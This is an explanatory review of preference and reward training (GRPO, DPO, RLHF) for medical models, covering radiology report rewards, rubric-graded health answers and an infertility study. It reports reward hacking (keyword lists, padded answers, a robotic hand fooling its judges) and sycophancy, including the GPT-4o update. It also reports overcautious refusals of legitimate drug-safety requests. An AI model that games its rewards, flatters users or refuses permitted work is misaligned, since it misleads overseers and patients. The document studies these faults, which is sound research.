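CheXalign fixed its pairs before training began and did not use the two middle reports in each set of four. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the usual way to train on checkable rewards, uses every answer and generates new ones as the model changes.

For each input, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a reward function gives them the scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the answer stands above or below the rest of its group:

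$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four reports on one X-ray and they score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the tokens of the fourth report more likely and those of the other three less likely, with the strongest push downward on the first.

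For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(q A_i,\ \text{clip}(q, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $q$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds $q$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, making a token in a good answer more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit until the model writes new answers. The last term is the same penalty for straying from the reference model that RLHF uses.

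The advantages depend only on how scores compare within the group. If the four reports had scored 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.304, their advantages would be the same as before. Training can therefore push hard on tiny differences, including ones that are only noise in the score. When all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. If none of the reports mentions a small nodule, none can earn credit for it.

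GRPO needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model trained on them, so the result depends heavily on the choice of score.

### The same training with four rewards

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) tests how much that choice matters. The researchers started from RadVLM, an eight-billion-parameter chest X-ray model already fine-tuned with supervision on more than a million image-text pairs. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, each using 512 X-rays, and the model wrote eight reports for each X-ray.

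Their main reward was RadCliQ, which combines several measures to match radiologists' judgements more closely than any one of them does. For comparison, they repeated the training with BERTScore, GLEU (a measure of overlapping word sequences) and RadGraph-F1, which extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports and scores the overlap.

| Reward | CheXbert | GREEN | RadGraph-F1 | Average length (characters) |
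|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 49.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 32.7 | 25.8 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 33.1 | 23.9 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 33.7 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 93 |

Training with three of the rewards improved every measure the team used. Training with RadGraph-F1 as the reward improved only the RadGraph-F1 score, and the reports shrank to less than half their original length. The models trained with other rewards scored higher even on RadGraph-F1, although part of that gap may be because the team trained on one version of the measure and reported another.

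The CheXbert column counts every finding equally, so common findings dominate it. Gundersen and colleagues also averaged over the 14 labels, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones. On that average, RadCliQ's gain was smaller, with the score rising from 30.5 to 33.4.

### When nonsense scores higher

RadGraph-F1 can score a jumble of keywords above a coherent report, a problem that Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) call reward inversion in *REVA-PO*. In their example, the radiologist reported clear lungs, no fluid or pneumonia, and a heart of normal size. A coherent draft with the same content scored 0.500, while a jumble of keywords that began "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion" scored 0.750. The score depends mainly on the clinical terms present and little on whether they form sentences.

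The team therefore used BLEU-4 as the reward, an old machine-translation measure that counts matching runs of up to four words. After GRPO, the model's F1 score on the 14 diagnostic labels rose from 0.474 to 0.506. With RadGraph-F1 as the reward, the F1 score reached only 0.480, a smaller improvement but not the collapse that Gundersen and colleagues saw. A third reward, direct agreement on the diagnostic labels, gave such erratic scores that training broke down early.

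It is surprising that a measure with no medical knowledge can train a model better than one built for radiology, but CheXalign reported a similar result, with BERTScore beating GREEN for the first CheXagent. A likely reason is that a measure can rank ordinary reports well and still fail on the strange text a model learns to produce during training. It is hard to match long runs of a radiologist's words without writing something like a real report. Still, matching words is only loosely related to being correct. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and the diagnostic labels disagreed for about a quarter of drafts on whether the draft was better or worse than its group's average.

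Newer rewards are designed to measure clinical content without encouraging keyword lists. In *SDR*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) treat a report as an unordered set of sentences, because the order of findings has no diagnostic meaning. One of their rewards averages how closely each sentence matches its nearest counterpart in the other report. Another uses only the worst match, so a single invented or missing finding can decide the score. The average-based reward gave the best overall results on one of the two datasets, but the usual evaluation measures are also averages, so they may undervalue a reward aimed at the worst error.

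In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a CT model on 90,678 scans with reference reports. They first used a language model to put the reports in a standard order and rewrite comparisons with earlier scans. Their GRPO reward checks whether the model describes each abnormality's severity, location, features and diagnosis correctly, and a table of synonyms keeps it from penalising a correct diagnosis that is worded differently.

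Six radiologists then drafted reports with and without the model's help. With it, they finished chest reports 29.6% faster, and two senior colleagues who did not know which drafts had used AI rated the assisted abdominal reports 11.3% more complete. This is better evidence of usefulness than any automatic score, but it covers the whole system, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

### Written criteria for open questions

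A parent who asks what to do about a baby's fever could get many good answers, so there is no single reference answer to compare them with. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, instead uses a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations. It has 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

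The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer includes or deducts points for something it must avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria apply. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose an answer can earn 10 points for telling the parent when to seek emergency care, 5 for asking the baby's age and 5 for explaining how to take a temperature, and loses 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does the first two but also recommends the drug gets 7 out of 20, or 35%.

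According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. That supports using it to grade ordinary answers.

HealthBench also measures reliability with worst-of-$k$, which takes the lowest score among $k$ answers to the same question and averages it over all questions. TechRound reports that the worst of 16 answers could score a third below the average, so a model averaging 60% might drop to about 40%. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. A hospital that uses such a model to answer the same question for hundreds of patients will get some dangerous answers, even if the average score is high.

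Average scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% and its later model o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, they scored 0% and 31.6%. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations between clinicians and AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, and 43.7 for answers written by physicians.

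OpenAI's large collection of physician judgements, which supporters of expert preferences cite, also gives some support to written criteria. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. At least part of what the physicians know is therefore being written down, which supporters of expert preferences consider very hard to do. OpenAI describes the rubrics as a way to measure progress and does not say how far it trains on them.

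### Training against a checklist

Other groups train on rubrics, using the share of points an answer earns as the reward in GRPO, and the gains can be large. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard rose 32.68 points to 38.98. The model also did better on six medical benchmarks than a matched model trained with GRPO and DPO. Having experts edit the criteria seems to help. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on physician-edited rubrics outperformed models trained on the automatically generated drafts.

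A score of 38.98 is higher than OpenAI's figure for o3, a far more capable general model. The two results may not be strictly comparable, but such a large gain by a small model raises the question of whether it learned medicine or just how to satisfy rubrics.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the graders' decisions. On medical answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. During training with the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

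The 83% figure was therefore a poor guide to how the grader would perform as a reward. Training reinforces answers the grader wrongly accepts, so its mistakes become more common than in the original test. Many of the mistakes were simple. The grader gave credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but those who compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

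### Inspecting and correcting the score

Critics conclude that any automatic score can be gamed, and that it means less the harder a developer trains on it. Supporters of checkable rewards accept much of this, but reply that people can inspect a gamed score and correct the fault, as Hein and colleagues did with GREEN. Human preferences can be gamed too, and a judge's choice between two answers doesn't come with a list of reasons that people could correct.

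*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides good evidence for both sides. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage was the ordinary rubric score, and appropriateness was the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

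The researchers traced much of the problem to the reward adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. They showed this without any training, by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

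Their correction puts related criteria into groups and gives credit only for complete groups:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the $k$-th group of criteria, $w_k$ is its total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. An answer that meets two of three criteria would earn two thirds of the points under addition but none under this rule. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

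Appropriateness rose to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was more a symptom than a cause in this case. A larger penalty for straying from the original model restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

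This supports the claim that people can inspect a score, and even find a fault in it before training begins. But the researchers knew where to look because they had held back a second set of physician-written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues needed a panel of three stronger models to find the fault, and Hein and colleagues noticed the repetition by reading the reports. A developer who watched only the training score would have seen steady progress in all three cases.

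The correction was also incomplete. Appropriateness was 36.8, still far below the original model's 54.1, although the original model reached that score partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for. Surprisingly, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers reached about the same coverage as the corrected rubric training, and its appropriateness ended above the original model's. However, its accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while the model trained on grouped criteria scored 65.1%.

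## The case that tuning swaps one failure for another

In the last of the rubric experiments, the score used in training went up while the score the researchers had held back fell by more than half. Sceptics think this happens often, and that developers usually miss it because they have no second score. A model's probabilities over possible answers sum to one, so any probability that training takes from a bad answer goes to other answers. Training reduces the faults that the score measures, but other faults can grow, and a developer who tests only for the original fault will see an improvement whether or not they do.

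### An early list of limits

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made this case early and thoroughly in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divided the method's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which only a different method could overcome.

One fundamental problem is that a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. In one experiment, people judged flat images of a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the judges couldn't tell this from a grasp. In another study, people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Developers often test the tuned model by asking people to judge it, so the tests tend to miss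 the same errors as the training.

Comparisons also record which output is better, but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value action A at 1, while they value action B at 10 in 40% of cases and overlook it in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. In a clinic, B might be a warning whose importance most raters miss.

Later work has supported much of the list. The padded X-ray reports and the rubric answers that fooled a weak grader are examples of the reward hacking that Casper and colleagues expected, although those models exploited automatic scores rather than people. Other problems have eased. Casper and colleagues described a basic trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback, but reference reports and AI judges can now supply many preference pairs cheaply. Checkable rewards avoid human approval, which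 fits their claim that some problems need a different method. They also wrote that it was unclear how far RLHF causes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but researchers have since explained much of the mechanism.

### One infertility model trained four ways

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* compares several training methods on the same clinical task, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model received details such as age, hormone levels, scan reports and medical history. It had to write out its reasoning and then give five answers: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, a regimen of drugs to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose.

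The team first fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, to imitate correct answers. They then made three more versions. They trained two of them further on material drawn from 1,678 selected cases, one with DPO and the other with GRPO. The third had no extra training, but its prompt contained treatment guidelines to consult only when unsure. The table shows the results on 821 test cases kept out of all training. A partial match means the model named at least one of the recorded diagnoses, and a full match means it named them all.

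| | SFT | DPO | GRPO | Guidelines in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type (correct) | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% | 90.83% |
| Treatment strategy (correct) | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% | 74.76% |
| Drug regimen (correct) | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% | 59.44% |
| Initial diagnosis (partial match) | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% | 87.21% |
| Initial diagnosis (full match) | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% | 16.09% |
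| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 | 48.38 |

DPO hardly changed the answers that came from a fixed list. Average accuracy across the first three rows fell only from 76.69% to 76.04%. But the share of patients for whom the model named any correct diagnosis fell by more than half, which a developer who looked only at those rows would have missed. The diagnosis was the only answer the model wrote as free text, and its wording varied so much that an AI judge had to compare it with the record.

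To check whether DPO had simply needed more training, the team ran it for longer on the same pairs.

| Passes through the pairs | Infertility type | Treatment strategy | Drug regimen | Average dose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 75.03% | 60.9% | 45.12 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 38% | 55.50 |
| Up to 10, with early stopping | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18% | 58.45 |

Standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was the right strategy for 483 of the 821 test patients, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 59%. After a second pass, the DPO model scored 12%. The team had set the longest run to stop when the loss on held-out examples no longer improved, but this did not prevent the collapse.

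GRPO did better, with the highest average accuracy, but its 77.14% was less than half a point above SFT. Its largest gain on a fixed-list answer, 2.68 points on treatment strategy, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its reward gave weights of 0.3 each to treatment strategy and drug regimen, and 0.2 each to infertility type and dose. The results don't fit a simple version of the sceptical argument, because accuracy improved on the initial diagnosis, which was not part of the reward, and fell slightly on drug regimen and dose, which were.

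The reward also did not score the written reasoning. Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both members of the research team, reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer. For each case they chose the best of three responses: the SFT model's, the GRPO model's, and the plan the patient's doctors had recorded, with reasoning drafted by ChatGPT-4o and checked by physicians. They chose the SFT answer in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the recorded plan in 22.6%. The researchers call this mismatch between automatic scores and clinical judgement the "alignment paradox".

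They also describe the clinical findings as exploratory, with good reason. The specialists gave the same score on only 41% of ratings, and weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.05, where 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is unreliable when nearly all scores are high, as they were here, but other measures also showed only fair agreement. One specialist preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of direct comparisons, the other in 54%. On a five-point scale, SFT scored 4.17 for reasoning against 4.08 for GRPO, and 4.21 against 4.09 for treatment feasibility. Neither difference was significant after correction.

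The ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct. SFT plans with exactly the right dose scored 4.23 for feasibility, and those with the wrong dose scored 4.19. The researchers think the specialists were judging whether each plan made sense as a whole. But the specialists may also have been responding to presentation, since they preferred the SFT answers to the decisions of the patients' own doctors. They also flagged unsupported content slightly more often in the SFT answers, which they preferred, than in the GRPO answers (18.5% versus 15%). The study therefore gives strong evidence that DPO damaged this model but weak evidence that GRPO made its advice worse.

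GRPO's results for different treatments show the trade-off more clearly, and they don't depend on the specialists' ratings. The model correctly identified 443 of the 483 patients who needed standard IVF, up from 418, but only 52 of the 96 who needed standard ICSI, down from 61. In ICSI, a single sperm is injected into the egg. The hospital's structured data mostly described the woman, while semen results, which are central to choosing ICSI, appeared only in free text. The researchers suggest that GRPO amplified this imbalance.

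Results for rarer treatments were mixed. For embryo testing for single-gene disorders, correct answers rose from 7 to 10 out of 16. The team had also added 25 hand-picked training cases for each of two difficult treatments. Correct answers rose from 9 to 12 out of 76 for a short-protocol form of IVF, but fell from 1 to 0 out of 16 for IVF combined with ICSI. Each change involved only one to three patients, so any of them could be due to chance.

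### Why good answers can lose probability

A simplified example shows how DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely, as Lambert observed. Suppose a model must answer with one word, and training can adjust only one internal quantity, which represents denial. Each unit of denial adds 3 to the score of "Never", adds 2 to the score of "No" and subtracts 2 from the score of "Yes". The model turns these scores into probabilities. A preference pair marks "No" as better than "Never", and the only way to widen the gap between them is to reduce denial. Reducing it by one unit has these effects:

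| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 85% | 23.5% |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Yes (in no pair) | +2 | 5% | 75.5% |

"No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 23 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model now usually answers "Yes".

Real models have many more adjustable quantities, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in them in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to answers with the same meaning, but can be catastrophic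 if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

Their analysis blames pairs whose two answers look alike to the model. Whatever the answers have in common largely cancels out, which leaves training to push along the difference between them, and that direction may lead away from both. They measure the similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b \rangle - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $b$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is their inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A higher score means that the two answers are more similar and the risk of displacement is greater.

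Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the preference pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

The same cause may explain the collapse in the infertility study, though the researchers did not test this. In at least 700 of the study's 1,678 selected cases, the SFT model had got only one field wrong, and in another 300 it had got every field right, so many of the preferred and rejected answers were probably very similar. Developers of medical models often want such pairs because they hope to correct one fault without changing the rest of the output.

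DPO's penalty for straying from the reference model, which ought to limit the damage, can favour making both answers in a pair less likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss also solves a version of the problem in which the penalty counts only the answers that appear in the pairs. If $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, its share of the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest when $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. At the optimum of this version, each answer in the pairs keeps at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the pairs has a reward at least as high. Pipano and colleagues replaced $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. The new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well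 as DPO on standard tests.

Another proposed cause is the "squeezing effect" described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), in which DPO moves probability from other answers to the one that was already most likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on test data. Displacement does the most harm where few answers are correct, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives as a reason why DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning. The infertility model had to choose one of 11 treatment strategies, so any probability lost by the correct one had to go to a wrong one.

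### When approval favours agreement

Sycophancy can arise even when the training algorithm works as intended. A rater may prefer a supportive answer to one that corrects the user, or may share the user's mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and training produces more of it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees with a share $p$ of the time before tuning. In the notation used earlier, tuning changes that share by

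$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers that agree, $m_0$ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Agreement grows whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will rise only to 2%, so firm knowledge gives some protection. Because the averages are exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

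Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

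In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had this fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

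The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model based on the other results. This closely matches what Casper and colleagues had warned about, because users' approval shaped the training and then helped the model pass testing.

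In medicine, agreeing with a user can mean writing false information about drugs. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The two were the same drug, and the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 47. Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21 times.

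The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness caused the fault, but they didn't test the models before and after preference tuning, so the study can't show that it did. Changing the prompt removed much of the problem without further training. When the prompt gave permission to refuse and told the model to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases.

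The team then fine-tuned two of the models to imitate 300 examples of good refusals, without using preference pairs. On cancer drugs not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. Both also improved on false requests about singers, writers and places, and their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

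The tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. Of 20 requests they should have fulfilled, half based on real drug-safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. Such refusals would be a serious fault in a system meant to pass on safety notices, though 20 requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate reliably.

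### Confidence after tuning

Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI finding that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration on question answering, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the finding shows that the problem can occur, but not how badly it affects current models.

The formula for the optimum suggests why tuning can make a model overconfident, even when every reward is correct. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have disease A and 30% have disease B, and the model starts with matching probabilities. A checkable reward gives 1 point for the right diagnosis and 0 for the wrong one, so answering A earns 0.7 on average and answering B earns 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55. The model then gives A a probability of 99%, although A is right for only 70% of these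 patients. Always answering A earns the most reward, but a doctor can no longer use the model's probabilities to decide which diagnoses to check.

To solve this, developers would have to reward honest statements of confidence, not just find better raters. For example, they could deduct the squared difference between the probability the model states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, the model then loses least on average by stating 70%.

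Misplaced confidence can also arise without preference tuning. The infertility model meant to consult guidelines only when unsure had been through SFT but not preference tuning. It chose the right drug regimen less often than the same model without guidelines, and the researchers suspect that it could not judge its own uncertainty.

### Are these faults of particular signals?

Supporters of tuning reply that these failures come from bad rewards, unsuitable pairs or a flawed loss function, and that developers can replace all three. Several of the results support this argument. Filtering out similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and choosing answers by reward reduced sycophancy wherever the reward favoured the truth.

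Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, offer further support from tests on eight families of open models. DPO made the models much safer against harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones and gave poorer answers. A new loss function that keeps both answers in each pair closer to their original probabilities made the models nearly as safe as DPO did, without either drawback. The trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore came largely from the DPO loss function.

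*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) rejects this reply in the case of sycophancy. It argues that human preferences depend on context in ways that a choice between two answers cannot record, whereas agreement with the user is simple enough to be recorded, so no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. This conclusion is too strong, since the reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues favoured correction on most questions. But the paper is right that more of the same data won't help, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons in their analysis and the raters' bias still remains.

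Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from growing while changing the rest of the tuned model's behaviour as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, including agreement implied by what an answer leaves out. A model trained against that program might learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

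Developers also have to notice a fault before they can fix it, and the usual training measures can hide it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, split a set of safety preference pairs in half by how evenly the model understood the two answers. Training on the uneven half produced a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers, which normally indicates success. But the models trained on the even half did better on safety tests, by up to four percentage points for one model.

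Supporters are therefore mostly right about individual faults, and the claim that tuning always swaps one failure for another is too strong. GRPO improved a diagnosis that its training score didn't cover, and the repair by Chen and colleagues left general medical knowledge almost intact. The sceptics' point about testing is harder to answer, because a developer has to look for damage in outputs that the training score doesn't cover. This can take little work, as in the infertility study, where the patients' records already contained the correct initial diagnosis and comparing it with the model's answer was enough to reveal the damage from DPO.

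## Which kinds of failure a preference signal can remove

A chest X-ray model can write a false report because it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one it could have produced, or because it lacks the necessary knowledge or cannot detect the tumour. In theory, preference tuning should help with the first kind of failure but not the second, because it reweights answers the model could already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, states that training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". How much preference tuning can repair therefore depends on what share of failures are of the first kind.

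### A test on one habit

*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) explains that a report-writing model trained by imitation learns phrases that often occur together and can attach them to unrelated features of the image. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether DPO could stop one such error, inventing earlier scans, without making the rest of the report worse.

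The researchers started from a model trained on MIMIC-CXR and picked 20,000 of its training reports that contained the letters "compar", since these were likely to mention an earlier scan. GPT-4 checked each report line by line, keeping lines that did not depend on an earlier scan, rewriting those that partly did, and marking lines for deletion if they depended on it entirely. "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present", while "No change from prior image" was deleted. This produced 19,806 usable pairs of edited and original reports.

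Most lines in the rejected originals were correct, and the team did not want training to penalise them. They therefore tried a weighted version of DPO, which replaces each $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ in the loss with

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th line of the report. Its weight $w_i$ is 1 if the line refers to an earlier scan or is the rewritten version of a line that did, and $\gamma$ otherwise. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 gives the unaffected lines no weight.

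The table compares three settings of $\gamma$ with the original model and with SFT on the edited reports. The last column gives experts' judgements on 33 X-rays, and the other columns cover all 1,383 in the test set. In this version of RadCliQ, a lower score is better.

| Training | Lines per report citing an earlier scan | RadCliQ | RadGraph-F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
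| None | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.201 | 64% |
| SFT | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 1.42 | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 1.36 | 0.197 | 70% |

DPO reduced the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. With $\gamma$ at 1 or 0, clinical accuracy stayed about the same. The largest reduction came with $\gamma$ at 0.5, but RadGraph-F1 fell significantly at that setting and the experts found more major errors.

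For each case, an expert (a radiologist or a radiology resident) read the five reports in random order without knowing which model had written which. The experts confirmed that DPO reduced the habit, although by less than the automatic count suggested. Their sample was small, and the rise from 64% to 85% amounts to seven reports. Oddly, a half weight also did more harm than either extreme, so part of that harm may be chance. DPO removed most of one fault, but the model remained unreliable. Even in the best versions, about six reports in ten contained an error likely to affect the patient's care.

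SFT, by contrast, improved accuracy the most but barely reduced references to earlier scans. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of these references from the training data, leaving 23,169 such lines in 19,806 edited reports, or 1.17 per report. The SFT model wrote 1.28 per report, so it was largely imitating its training data. DPO did better because a reference that GPT-4 missed appears in both versions of the report and mostly cancels out of the loss. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can learn from partly cleaned reports when SFT cannot. Banerjee and colleagues went further and concluded that clean data alone is not enough and the DPO loss is necessary, but the experiment doesn't show that SFT would fail on fully cleaned reports.

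Training on pairs this similar risks likelihood displacement, but DPO did not wreck this model as it did the infertility model. The team used a very low learning rate, saved a copy of the model every 2,000 steps, and chose the copy with the best combined ranking for accuracy and for avoiding invented comparisons, which may have protected it.

### Later work on invented comparisons

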